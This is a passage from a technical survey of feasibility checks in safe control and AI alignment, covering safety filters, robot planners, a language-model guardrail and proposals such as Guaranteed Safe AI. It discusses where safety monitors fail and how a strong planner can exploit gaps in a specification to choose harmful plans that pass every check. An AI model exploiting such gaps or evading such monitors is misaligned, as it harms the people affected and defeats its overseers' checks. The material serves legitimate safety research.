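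In the example of the vehicle and the wall, suppose the initial policy always coasts. A moving vehicle will eventually hit the wall under this policy, so the feasible region contains only parked vehicles. In the first round, a parked vehicle has to stay parked, because any other action would take it out of this region. For a moving vehicle, no action delays the crash longer than braking. If the learner breaks ties in favour of braking, the new policy brakes at every speed.

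The feasible region of this new policy is the whole viable set, since full braking saves every vehicle that can be saved. So in the second round, the learner can pursue reward anywhere in that set. A parked vehicle with enough room may now accelerate, and a vehicle at (8, 3) coasts instead of braking.

Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks from one round to the next. The new policy keeps the system inside the old region, so every state there stays in the new one. Inside the old region, the long-term reward never falls, and outside it, the measure of infeasibility never rises. Both the reward and the measure converge to their best possible values.

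CPO, by comparison, tries to meet the same cost limit from the start. Feasible policy iteration requires the policy to preserve only the safety it already has, so the policy can improve the reward in some states while it is still learning to be safe in others.

The proof covers systems with finitely many states, no randomness and exact calculations. With neural networks, the region is only an estimate. Yang and colleagues report no violations on tasks with few state variables, but on larger tasks they report only that violations were fewer than with other methods. The early policies are also unsafe outside their own regions, so a designer would train them in a simulator.

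### What a perfect filter costs

If a filter overrides the policy, the policy might learn less than it could have. It might also keep proposing the same unsafe action, so that the system switches back and forth between the policy and the filter. Oh and colleagues prove that the most permissive safety filter, which blocks only the actions that could lead out of the viable set, causes no lasting loss of reward. The theorem also requires that every episode start in the viable set, that the dynamics and rewards stay the same over time, and that the rewards are bounded.

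The policy trains with the filter in place, as if the filter were part of the environment. The environment and the filter together form an ordinary decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here, as long as it still explores enough.

The proof compares two learners. One can propose any action $a$ in state $s$, and the filter turns it into $\phi(s,a)$. The other knows the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and chooses only among them. For any estimate $V$ of later reward, the best that each can do is the same:

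$$\max_{a}\left[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and can output any of them. At (8, 3), the first learner can propose three actions, but the filter maps them to only two, coasting and braking, which are the same two the second learner can choose. Repeating this calculation from any starting estimate leads to the same function $V$, so both learners have the same optimal reward in every state.

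The theorem shows that checking first does not reduce the reward achievable by the best policy that is always safe, though a policy that may crash can still get more. This result applies to the end of training and does not cover how long training takes. The filter has to stay on after training because the policy may still propose unsafe actions.

If the filter keeps the system inside a smaller control invariant set, learning converges only to the best policy within that set, as with the cautious designer whose vehicle stopped a metre short of the wall.

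Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task the robot had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other used the test from model predictive shielding, which gave a fallback policy up to 100 simulated steps to bring the robot to rest. They compared both filters with CPO and with an unfiltered learner whose episode ended at the first violation, running each method five times.

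The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The network filter had some, but fewer than CPO or the unfiltered learner. On the goal task, all methods except CPO reached about the same reward within 100,000 steps, and CPO caught up later. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter learned fastest and reached the highest reward, probably because fast driving near a wall produces many unsafe proposals that the filter can remove.

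Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments show that an approximate filter can be permissive enough on two tasks. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy and leave out the 2 million simulated steps used to train the fallback policy, which both filters rely on. The simulating filter also needs an accurate simulator whenever the robot acts.

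## Learned models: robots and language-model agents

A household robot or a shopping agent rarely comes with an accurate simulator of its surroundings, so its designer has to learn at least one part of the feasibility check (the dynamics, the constraint or the viable set) from data. If a learned part is wrong, an action can pass every check and still lead the agent to violate the actual constraint.

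| Learned part | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The training data come only from dry roads, where braking removes two units of speed | At (4, 4) on a wet road, the model predicts a stop within 2 metres, but the vehicle needs 6 |
| Constraint | The network that finds walls in camera images misses a glass one | The planner predicts the vehicle's position correctly but counts a crash as safe |
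| Viable set | The network labels (4, 4) as viable | The planner permits acceleration at (8, 3) |

The planner's calculations are correct in all three cases. If it runs the backward recursion on a learned model, it computes that model's viable set, and a finer grid or a longer search only makes the result match the model more closely. A robust check can account for the difference between the model and the real system only if the designer knows the model's largest error, but tests of a neural network usually measure only the average error.

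### A guarantee that holds in the model

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, 2026) built an agent for simulated household tasks that separates the learned part of the feasibility check from the hand-written part. A network that handles both images and text explores the rooms and records facts, such as which objects are in the fridge. Hand-written rules give the preconditions and effects of every action. A language model then writes the plan, while the program blocks every token (a word or part of a word) that could not continue the name of an action whose preconditions hold in the current state. After each action, the program updates the state and checks the preconditions again.

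Every finished plan is therefore executable under the rules. It also works in the simulated home if the rules are correct and the agent has identified the objects correctly. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in identifying objects. Averaged over three sizes of language model, the agent missed or misplaced an object in 2.3% of tasks in one simulator, VirtualHome, and 4.5% in another, ALFWorld. A typical cause was a small object, such as a fork, that blended into a tabletop. The agent recorded the objects correctly but still failed to reach the goal in only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks.

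An applicable action can still lead to a dead end or away from the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore added a tree search that compares many continuations by their estimated distance from the goal. With their largest model, token blocking alone solved 32.3% of ALFWorld tasks, tree search alone solved 29.2%, and the two together solved 95.5%. In VirtualHome, where plans are shorter, either method alone solved at least 98.5% of tasks.

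### States that the representation merges

A planner that works from images or text first compresses them into a list of numbers, called a representation. If the vehicle's representation records its distance from the wall but not its speed, the states (4, 3) and (4, 4) get the same representation, even though the vehicle can stop in time from (4, 3) but not from (4, 4).

No later check on this representation alone can tell the two states apart. Flyxion, in *Against Latent Fundamentalism*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation of state $x$, and let $G$ be any check that receives only the representation:

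$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \ \Rightarrow\ G(\phi(x_1)) = G(\phi(x_2)).$$

If a dead end and a viable state share a representation, the check has to accept both or reject both, so it either admits the dead end or rules out the viable state. A larger network for $G$ makes no difference. If 30% of the states that share a representation are dead ends, no check can classify more than 70% of them correctly.

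The proof does not apply to a check that also uses earlier observations. A vehicle now 4 metres from the wall is moving at speed 3 if it was 7 metres away one step ago, and at speed 4 if it was 8 metres away. Two consecutive distance readings are therefore enough to distinguish the merged states.

Training a representation to predict observations well does not necessarily prevent it from merging states with different futures. Flyxion gives the example of an intact beam and a beam with a hidden crack, which produce the same sensor readings until someone puts a heavy load on them. A network trained only on recordings of lightly loaded beams has no basis for separating the two, however many recordings it gets. Deliberate load tests would supply the missing information. A designer can also search for merged states by comparing what the system can reach from states with the same representation.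 Finding one pair with different futures proves that the representation is inadequate, but it may still be inadequate if the search finds none.

Learned representations can nearly merge distinct states. One task in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* has a robot arm carry a cube that may slip into a hole in the table. The arm fills most of the camera image, and the representation barely changes when the cube moves. The planner dropped the cube and moved the arm into the pose shown in the goal image. It completed the task in only 0.5% of episodes, while policies that learned directly from the same representation succeeded in 25% to 32.5%. The representation therefore probably kept some information about the cube, but the planner's score did not use it well.

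### How small risks add up

Suppose a learned check is so accurate that each step has only a 0.1% chance of a violation, provided that all earlier steps were clean. The chance of 1,000 clean steps in a row is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. The table shows the chance that a run has no violations for different risks.

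| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

An average risk of 0.1% can also come entirely from a few settings. If the check fails only in the one building in a thousand that has glass walls, a robot in any other building may run indefinitely without a violation. A designer therefore needs to know whether errors are spread evenly over all runs or concentrated in a few. The risk can also be higher in use than in tests, because a planner that searches for high scores tends to choose actions where the model is wrong.

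Nguyen and colleagues, who study robots controlled by large pretrained networks, prove a limit on how much worse their method's choice can be than the best available action. The limit covers only a single decision and does not automatically extend to a whole run, because each action changes the situation in which the robot makes its next decision. A result for the whole run would need a limit on the method's error in every situation the robot could reach.

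### Feasible-future mass

In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues ask how a robot should choose its next movements if it takes into account how many safe ways of finishing the task each choice leaves open. They keep the network that controls the robot unchanged and give each candidate action $a$ the weight

$$q(a) \propto \pi(a)\; e^{\beta R(a) - \lambda C(a)}\; Z(a).$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the action, $R(a)$ and $C(a)$ are its immediate reward and safety cost, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ determine how much these matter. The last factor is the feasible-future mass:

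$$Z(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{task completed safely}\}\; e^{\beta R' - \lambda C'}\right]$$

The average is over everything that could happen after $a$ if the same network keeps controlling the robot. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the robot finishes the task within its safety budget and 0 otherwise. $R'$ and $C'$ are the later reward and cost. With $\beta = \lambda = 0$, the mass is the probability of finishing the task within the budget.

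Suppose the network proposes three movements, with $\beta = \lambda = 0$:

| Movement | Network's probability | Chance of finishing safely | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Left | 30% | 10% | 3% | 33% |
| Back | 10% | 60% | 6% | 67% |

The movement that the network ranks lowest gets the largest weight. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the support of the mass (whether it is above zero) from its magnitude. Moving forward has no support, so it is ruled out however strongly the network prefers it. Moving left and moving back both have support, and the difference in magnitude favours moving back. An existential check tests only for support, so it ignores this difference.

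A mass of zero means that the task has no chance of a safe finish under this policy, though another controller might still succeed. Suppose the vehicle is at speed 10, 45 metres from the wall, where it has to brake ten times in a row, and the task is to come to rest. A policy that brakes with probability 0.9 at each step has a mass of $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. One that brakes with probability 0.5 has a mass of 0.1%, and one that never brakes has a mass of zero. The state is viable in all three cases, so a backup controller that brakes fully would save the vehicle.

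Calculating the mass during operation is rarely practical. The designer could simulate $n$ futures for each of $N$ candidate actions and count the safe finishes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this identifies the best action with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2 z^2 \rho^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}, \qquad \rho = 1 - e^{-\Delta/4}.$$

This version of the formula assumes $\beta = \lambda = 0$. Here $z$ is the smallest mass among the candidates with support, and $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest weights. With three candidates, a smallest mass of 10% and a best weight twice the next one, the formula requires about 9,500 simulated futures per candidate to be right 95% of the time. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case.

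### Feasible-future decoding on a robot

The method that Nguyen and colleagues tested replaces the mass with a rough score, which it calculates from recent events such as failed movements and safety costs. It works as follows:

1. The network proposes an action.
2. A gate accepts the action unless it repeats a movement that failed or is linked to a collision, or breaks one of a few fixed rules.
3. If the gate objects, the method considers the network's twelve most likely actions along with the proposal. It drops those that are far less likely than the best or that it predicts to be unsafe.
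4. It ranks the rest by their likelihood, the predicted safety of the next movements and the rough score. It executes the winner if a final check allows the replacement, and the original proposal otherwise.

The gate saves computation, but it can let through a movement after which the robot can never finish safely. Any movement that has not yet failed and breaks no fixed rule passes at step 2, and the method then never evaluates the alternatives.

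The tests covered three tasks in simulated homes. For each task, the team used one network trained mainly for success and one trained for safety as well. "Ordinary" means that the robot executed the network's proposals unchanged.

| Task | Network | Success, ordinary | Success, new method | Reduction in safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Success | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.9% |
| Pick up an object | Safety | 92.5% | 93.1% | 14.1% |
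| Find an object | Success | 78.0% | 75.5% | 57.5% |
| Find an object | Safety | 85.0% | 85.0% | 23.7% |
| Fetch an object | Success | 48.8% | 51.2% | 28.4% |
| Fetch an object | Safety | 57.0% | 55.8% | 13.3% |

The safety cost fell in all six settings, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary sampling. A comparison method that ranked actions only by likelihood and the safety of the next movements reduced the safety cost by 36% to 88%, but it also lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. Part of its reduction in safety cost came from shorter episodes, which left the robot less time to collide with things.

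These results are weaker evidence for the mass formula than for the method as a whole. In a separate comparison, the team removed only the rough score and kept the record of failed movements. Adding the score back reduced violations in five of the six settings. In the sixth, finding an object with the success-trained network, it increased violations and lowered success by 3 points, although the complete method had its largest gain in this setting. The team also tuned the method on about a tenth of the episodes it later used for the results.

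Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version closer to the formula, which simulated four futures for each of up to three actions, at most once per episode. On the fetching task with the safety-trained network, the share of episodes that completed the task without a safety violation rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, a gain of four episodes out of 172. Overall success stayed at 58.7%, so about half of the completed tasks still involved a violation. Four futures are too few to identify a dead end reliably, because an action with a 10% chance of finishing safely would still fail in all four about two thirds of the time.

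### A guardrail for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models classify outputs as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. Blocking can be unsafe when an agent acts in the world. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer leaves the car heading for it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore built a safety filter that takes text as input and supplies a replacement action (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2026).

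The filter estimates the Hamilton-Jacobi function with its sign reversed, so that safe states have $V(z) \ge 0$:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the recent text and $\ell$ is the margin before failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The team used reinforcement learning to train a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model to estimate this value for every action and to pick a safe action when needed. The formula treats each text as describing exactly one state, but Pandya and colleagues note that a text may fit several, in which case a robust version would require all of them to be safe.

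In the main test, a simulated car drove past obstacles. The agent read a description of the obstacles' distances and angles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows what happened when each policy drove the car by itself.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic policy, taught by the policy above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
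| The guardrail's policy | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic policy, taught by a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The myopic policies learned from verdicts on single actions, while the guardrail learned from what happened over many steps. The guardrail did much better than the myopic policy that learned from a language model's verdicts, but worse than the one that learned from the verdicts of the policy with access to the true state. Those verdicts already took later consequences into account, and they are rarely available outside a simulator. So the quality of information about the future mattered more than whether the learner saw whole runs.

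The general-purpose models in this comparison are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and the other models, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, date from July to September 2024. The test therefore does not show how well the models of late 2026 would drive without special training.

The guardrail was better at identifying viable states than at predicting whether its own recovery policy would succeed. Its classifications of which states could still be saved agreed almost perfectly with those of the policy that had access to the true state. But it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy crashed. It let the other 44% through because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover. Likewise, an existential check can show that a recovery exists without showing that the policy in control would achieve it.

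A recovery policy also needs a monitor that intervenes early enough. Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor to flag an action only if the next state was a crash. They combined it with the myopic policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs, but the combination did little better than the unprotected agent, because the monitor often reacted too late for the car to avoid the obstacle. The guardrail gave the highest success rate for all three protected agents, which ranged from one to eight billion parameters. Stopping the simulation at the first sign of danger produced the fewest crashes, but a real car would keep moving after the warning.

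The shopping test shows a dead end in an ordinary office task. An agent has a cart of seven items worth $469.89 and may remove up to five of them before checkout, when the total must be at most $50. The items cost $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. An unprotected Llama model removed the $68.50 item and then the $23.95 one, after which it could still succeed. It then removed the $14.47 item, which led to a dead end. With two removals left, the lowest total it could reach was $50.99, by removing the two most expensive items and keeping those for $34.00 and $16.99.

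Over eight starting carts, the guardrail and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each stayed within the budget seven times, while the Llama models did so four or five times. With only eight carts, a difference of two or three successes could easily be due to chance.

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail's instructions already contained the correct steering action, so the test mainly measured whether it could word the advice persuasively.

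### Rejecting targets that the agent cannot reach

Some planners choose intermediate targets first and then work out how to reach them. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, add a check between the two stages. In one of their test worlds, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it fights a monster. It can never put either item down. A network that generates targets can make two mistakes here:

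- It may propose a state that cannot exist, such as a picture of the world without the agent in it.
- It may propose a real state that the agent can no longer reach, such as one without the sword after the agent has picked it up.

In one experiment, the network made the first mistake in about 3% of its proposals and the second in about 5%. If mistakes are independent, a chain of five targets contains at least one bad target about a third of the time.

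The added check estimates how many steps $D$ the agent's policy needs to reach a target $g$ from state $s$. It learns from the rule

$$D(s,g) = 1 + D(s',g),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The value is 0 once the agent has arrived and infinite if the episode ends first. The check rejects a target if the agent is very unlikely to arrive within the permitted number of steps. Like feasible-future mass, the result depends on the policy.

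A common way to train a feasibility check is to treat states that the agent happened to reach as if they had been its targets. These examples include no impossible targets, so a check trained only on them may approve one. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a quarter of their training targets from the network that generates targets and another quarter from other episodes. Planners with the check pursued fewer impossible targets and did better on unfamiliar tasks.

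### Reachability in the score

Other designs add information about reachable futures to the score or use it to filter plans. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate whether the agent can reach one state from another within a given number of steps. The table compares this design with the others.

| Work | What it checks | When | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
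| Zhao and colleagues | Whether the policy can reach a target in time | Before the agent pursues the target or learns from it | Fewer impossible targets, better results on new tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the goal is reachable in the steps that remain | While the search scores plans | Higher success on four of five tasks, at best from 52.8% to 83.6% |
| *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* | Whether the first ten steps of a plan match recorded motion | After the planner generates plans, before it chooses | Average score up from 95.6 to 97.7 |
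| *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* | The expected time to the goal over eight sampled futures | While the search scores plans | Average success up from 45.4% to 66.8% |
| Albinhassan and colleagues | Whether an action's preconditions hold | While the language model writes the action | ALFWorld success up from 29.2% to 95.5% when added to search |

Li and colleagues' planner reduces a plan's cost if the goal looks reachable from one of the plan's predicted states, but it does not exclude other plans. At the strongest setting the team tried, the reduced cost is 15% of the original, so the planner can still choose a plan that fails the reachability check if its predicted distance to the goal is small enough. The largest gain was on a task where a wall blocks the direct route, and most of that gain came from training. Success rose from 52.8% to 74.8%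 with the new training alone, and to 83.6% when the planner also used the reachability estimate.

If a recorded trajectory took 12 steps to get from one state to another, the method's training labels mark the second state as unreachable within 8 steps, even if a shorter, unrecorded route exists. The network may therefore rule out plans that would work.

The action-gating method for diffusion planners tests whether the robot can carry out the beginning of a plan. When the researchers shuffled the actions in part of a recorded run, the method's signal separated the altered steps from the rest with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because the test covers only the beginning, it would pass a plan whose movements are realistic but lead to a dead end. Extending the test to 20 steps or more could make the results worse, because prediction errors build up.

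The contingency planner handles outcomes that the agent cannot undo. In the paper's example, the direct route to a goal takes 10 steps but crosses thin ice. Half the time, the agent falls through and loses the whole 50-step episode. The direct route therefore takes $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30$ steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A model that predicts only the average outcome places the agent somewhere between crossing and falling, so the fall never appears in the predictions the planner uses.

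Sampling several futures can reveal the fall, but the score must also reflect that the fall is permanent. Falling takes one step, so a planner that uses a symmetric distance assumes that climbing out also takes one step, and that the fall adds at most one step to the journey. The paper's planner instead learns a time-to-goal that can differ by direction. No recorded episode shows an agent climbing out, so training raises the estimated time for doing so. With the same eight sampled futures, this score gave 88.9% success on four tasks, compared with 61.1% for a symmetric one.

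Like any planner with a finite penalty, this one still accepts some risk. If the chance of falling is $p$, crossing the ice takes $10 + 40p$ steps on average, so the planner chooses the ice over the 20-step detour whenever $p$ is below 25%.

The planner also needs a forecast long enough to show why a detour is worthwhile. When a robot has to push a block around a pit, the safe route first takes the robot away from the goal and rarely fits within the forecast. The contingency planner succeeded in 13.5% of episodes, while the original planner, which pushed the block straight across the pit, succeeded in 37.5%.

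## Alignment proposals that limit an agent to feasible plans

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed restricting general-purpose agents with something like a feasibility check. Such an agent might buy groceries, write software or run a laboratory, so its designer cannot define safety by a single measurement, such as distance from a wall. The proposals differ in what has to be feasible and when the check happens.

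### A target range instead of a maximum

Most planners try to maximize some total, such as reward. If the total captures the designer's intention imperfectly, the largest value may come from an extreme action that nobody wanted. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that must instead act so that the expected total falls within a target range, called an aspiration.

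A target is feasible if it lies within the interval from the lowest to the highest expected total that any policy could achieve. The agent calculates these bounds by working backwards from the end of the task. It finds $\underline V(s)$ and $\overline V(s)$ for each state $s$, and $\underline Q(s,a)$ and $\overline Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in that state.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the procedure for a single target value:

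1. Give each action its own target. This is the current target if the action's interval contains it, and the nearest end of the interval otherwise.
2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their average target equal the current one.
4. Execute the chosen action and observe the next state.
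5. If the action's target lay a fraction $\lambda$ of the way up the action's interval, set the new target the same fraction of the way up the next state's interval.

The post's example is a robot butler that buys apples. It can walk to the market, stay at home, or take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability 2/3. At the market it buys either three or six apples.

| Choice at home | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest expected number of apples |
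|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target range is 2.5 to 3 apples. The butler can take the bus because the bus's interval, 2 to 4, contains this range. The range starts a quarter of the way up that interval and ends halfway up. The same positions in the market's interval, 3 to 6, give a new range of 3.75 to 4.5. If the butler buys three apples with probability 5/8 and six with probability 3/8, it gets 4.125 on average, the middle of the new range. If the bus is late, the butler gets no apples and its target becomes zero. The average over both outcomes is $\tfrac23 \times 4.125 = 2.75$ apples, which is inside the original range.

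Rescaling works because each end of an action's interval is an average over the next states. If $\delta$ is the amount that this step adds to the total, and $s'$ is the next state, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta + \underline V(s') + \lambda\left(\overline V(s') - \underline V(s')\right)\right] = \underline Q(s,a) + \lambda\left(\overline Q(s,a) - \underline Q(s,a)\right).$$

The left side is what the agent expects to achieve if it meets its new target in every next state, and the right side is the target it gave the action. Because the two sides are equal and every new target is feasible, backward induction from the end of the task proves that the expected total equals the original target, provided that target was feasible at the start. In control theory terms, the pairs of a state and a feasible target form a control invariant set, so the planning problem is recursively feasible.

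The proof assumes finitely many states, no way to return to an earlier state, full observation of the current state, and a model with the correct probabilities. If the bus actually arrives in time on only one day in three, the same choices bring home 1.375 apples on average, and the guarantee fails.

Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers only the average. On a single trip, the butler brings home zero, three or six apples, and only three is inside the range. With the probabilities above, it brings home three on 5 trips out of 12. This hardly matters for weekly shopping, because the errors even out. But an agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial value could meet the target by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by keeping each action's target close to the current one, but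 it cannot always do so. If the butler wants 2.5 apples and walks, its target rises to 3, the bottom of the interval, and from then on it behaves like an agent that minimises apples.

To limit rare disasters, Dima and colleagues let the user set a maximum probability for an undesired event and a minimum probability for a desired one. They also let the user set goals for several totals at once, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. The feasible set is then a polytope, which the algorithm approximates from the inside using the results of a few reference policies. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, but a general agent's environment has far too many transitions to list. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* replaces the exact calculation with learning and reports promising preliminary results in multi-armed bandits, which are repeated choices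 among a few options. These problems do not test whether the agent can keep a target feasible over a long plan.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee. Producing one takes a world model $m$, a safety specification $\psi$ and a verifier. The specification assigns each policy $\pi$ a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that it injures someone within a year. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the policy qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set $P$. The admissible set therefore consists of policies:

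$$\{\pi : V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq P\}$$

Here $V_\psi(\pi,m)$ is the range of values that the verifier has established. Designers fix the condition in advance but never have to compute the whole set. The verifier tests one candidate at a time, regardless of its source, much as a safety filter tests one proposed action. It can do this before deployment or for each output as the system runs. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

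Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible, which makes the check robust. Because predicting a person exactly would be too hard, they suggest defining a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them.

The proof applies to the real system only if the model is accurate, and small chances of model error add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The safe mode serves as a terminal set, so the proof must also show that the system can reach it.

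Dalrymple directs a £59 million programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Its original aim, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that AI had progressed faster than expected and that the agency would broaden the programme's toolkit instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the current goal as having fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls. Engineers can often state requirements for such systems, so they are easier to verify than an agent that may do anything.

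### Simulated risk with a threshold

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, uses the word "admissible" for a different kind of check. For every candidate policy, the system simulates many runs, each with its own draw of circumstances and of assumptions about people's values. It then estimates two risks. One is $\hat p$, the share of runs that violate a constraint. The other is the tail risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. An institution sets limits $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, and a policy is admissible if

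$$\hat p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \text{tail risk} \le \kappa.$$

The system compares the expected utility of the policies that pass.

The system runs all its simulations before the check, so it is a predict-then-evaluate planner with a threshold. It gives each policy a utility score and two risk scores, discards the policy if either risk score is too high, and ranks the rest by utility. Giving the discarded policies a score of $-\infty$ would produce the same choice, as in the equivalence of the two loops. The institution sets the limits in advance, but the admissible set still depends on which policies the system simulates and on chance.

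Suppose the limit on constraint violations is 1% of runs, and a policy's true rate is 2%. With 100 simulations, the policy passes if at most one run contains a violation, which happens 40% of the time. With 1,000 simulations, it passes about 1% of the time. But if the system independently tests 20 such policies with 1,000 simulations each, the chance that at least one passes is almost a fifth. Duffey recommends reporting confidence intervals. A designer could go further and require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit. To support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the system would need about 300 simulated runs with no violations.

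Running more simulations does not help detect dead ends beyond the horizon. Duffey's condition has no counterpart to a terminal set, so the simulated runs must be long enough to include the eventual violation.

Duffey argues that a guardrail that blocks actions based on predicted harm needs a threshold, because it has to trade false alarms against rare catastrophes. Where to set the threshold depends on values, so Duffey assigns that choice to an accountable institution. Outsiders can at least dispute the choice if the threshold is explicit, whereas a single combined score can hide it.

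### Constraints that miss what people care about

A physical constraint, such as a wall, is much easier to specify than a ban on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. The paper suggests, roughly, that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose outcomes range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the chatbot's advice leads to 0.5, and saying nothing would have led to 0.7. The advice is harmful if the default is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4. Much of the disagreement about harm is therefore likely to become disagreement about the default.

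A designer can prevent some harms without a full account of human values. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie explain an earlier version of Dalrymple's plan with the example of hearing. Keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's ears, and the designer doesn't need to understand music. Dalrymple and colleagues add examples such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These rules work because a single measurable quantity or list covers most of the harm.

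It is hard to find such a quantity for manipulation. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple hoped to find rules that would be sufficient for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

This objection applies to both designs, because a planner that scores predicted futures also needs a description of what people want. In one respect, the designer has to specify less for a constraint, which only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not rank the others. But a mistaken hard constraint blocks a good plan no matter how large its benefits are, whereas large enough benefits could outweigh a mistaken penalty.

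### Harmful plans that pass the check

Suppose an agent finds 1,000 plans that satisfy every constraint, and ten of them cause a harm that the designer forgot to exclude. If the agent picks one at random, the chance of harm is 1%. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will choose a harmful one whenever causing the harm saves money or time. A more capable planner is more likely to find such plans.

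Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As a partial remedy, they propose specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimisation brings no benefit. This does not help if the system also maximises a separate reward among the policies that pass, because maximising that reward favours exploiting an omission as strongly as it would in a planner without a feasibility check.

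An aspiration-based agent aims for a target range instead of maximising. Many policies usually meet the target, and Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among them partly at random, with higher probabilities for actions that do well on general safety criteria. They argue that a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. Whether this argument holds depends on how rare harmful plans are and how many tasks the agent performs.

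Scorers can also use randomness. A quantilizer, for instance, ranks actions by expected return and picks one at random from a top fraction. The weakness therefore comes from strongly optimising an incomplete description, and a designer can reduce it with or without a feasibility check.

### World models that cover people and societies

A general agent's model might have to cover chemistry, computers, markets and people. Kolly and Segerie call building such a model potentially one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, although Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible.

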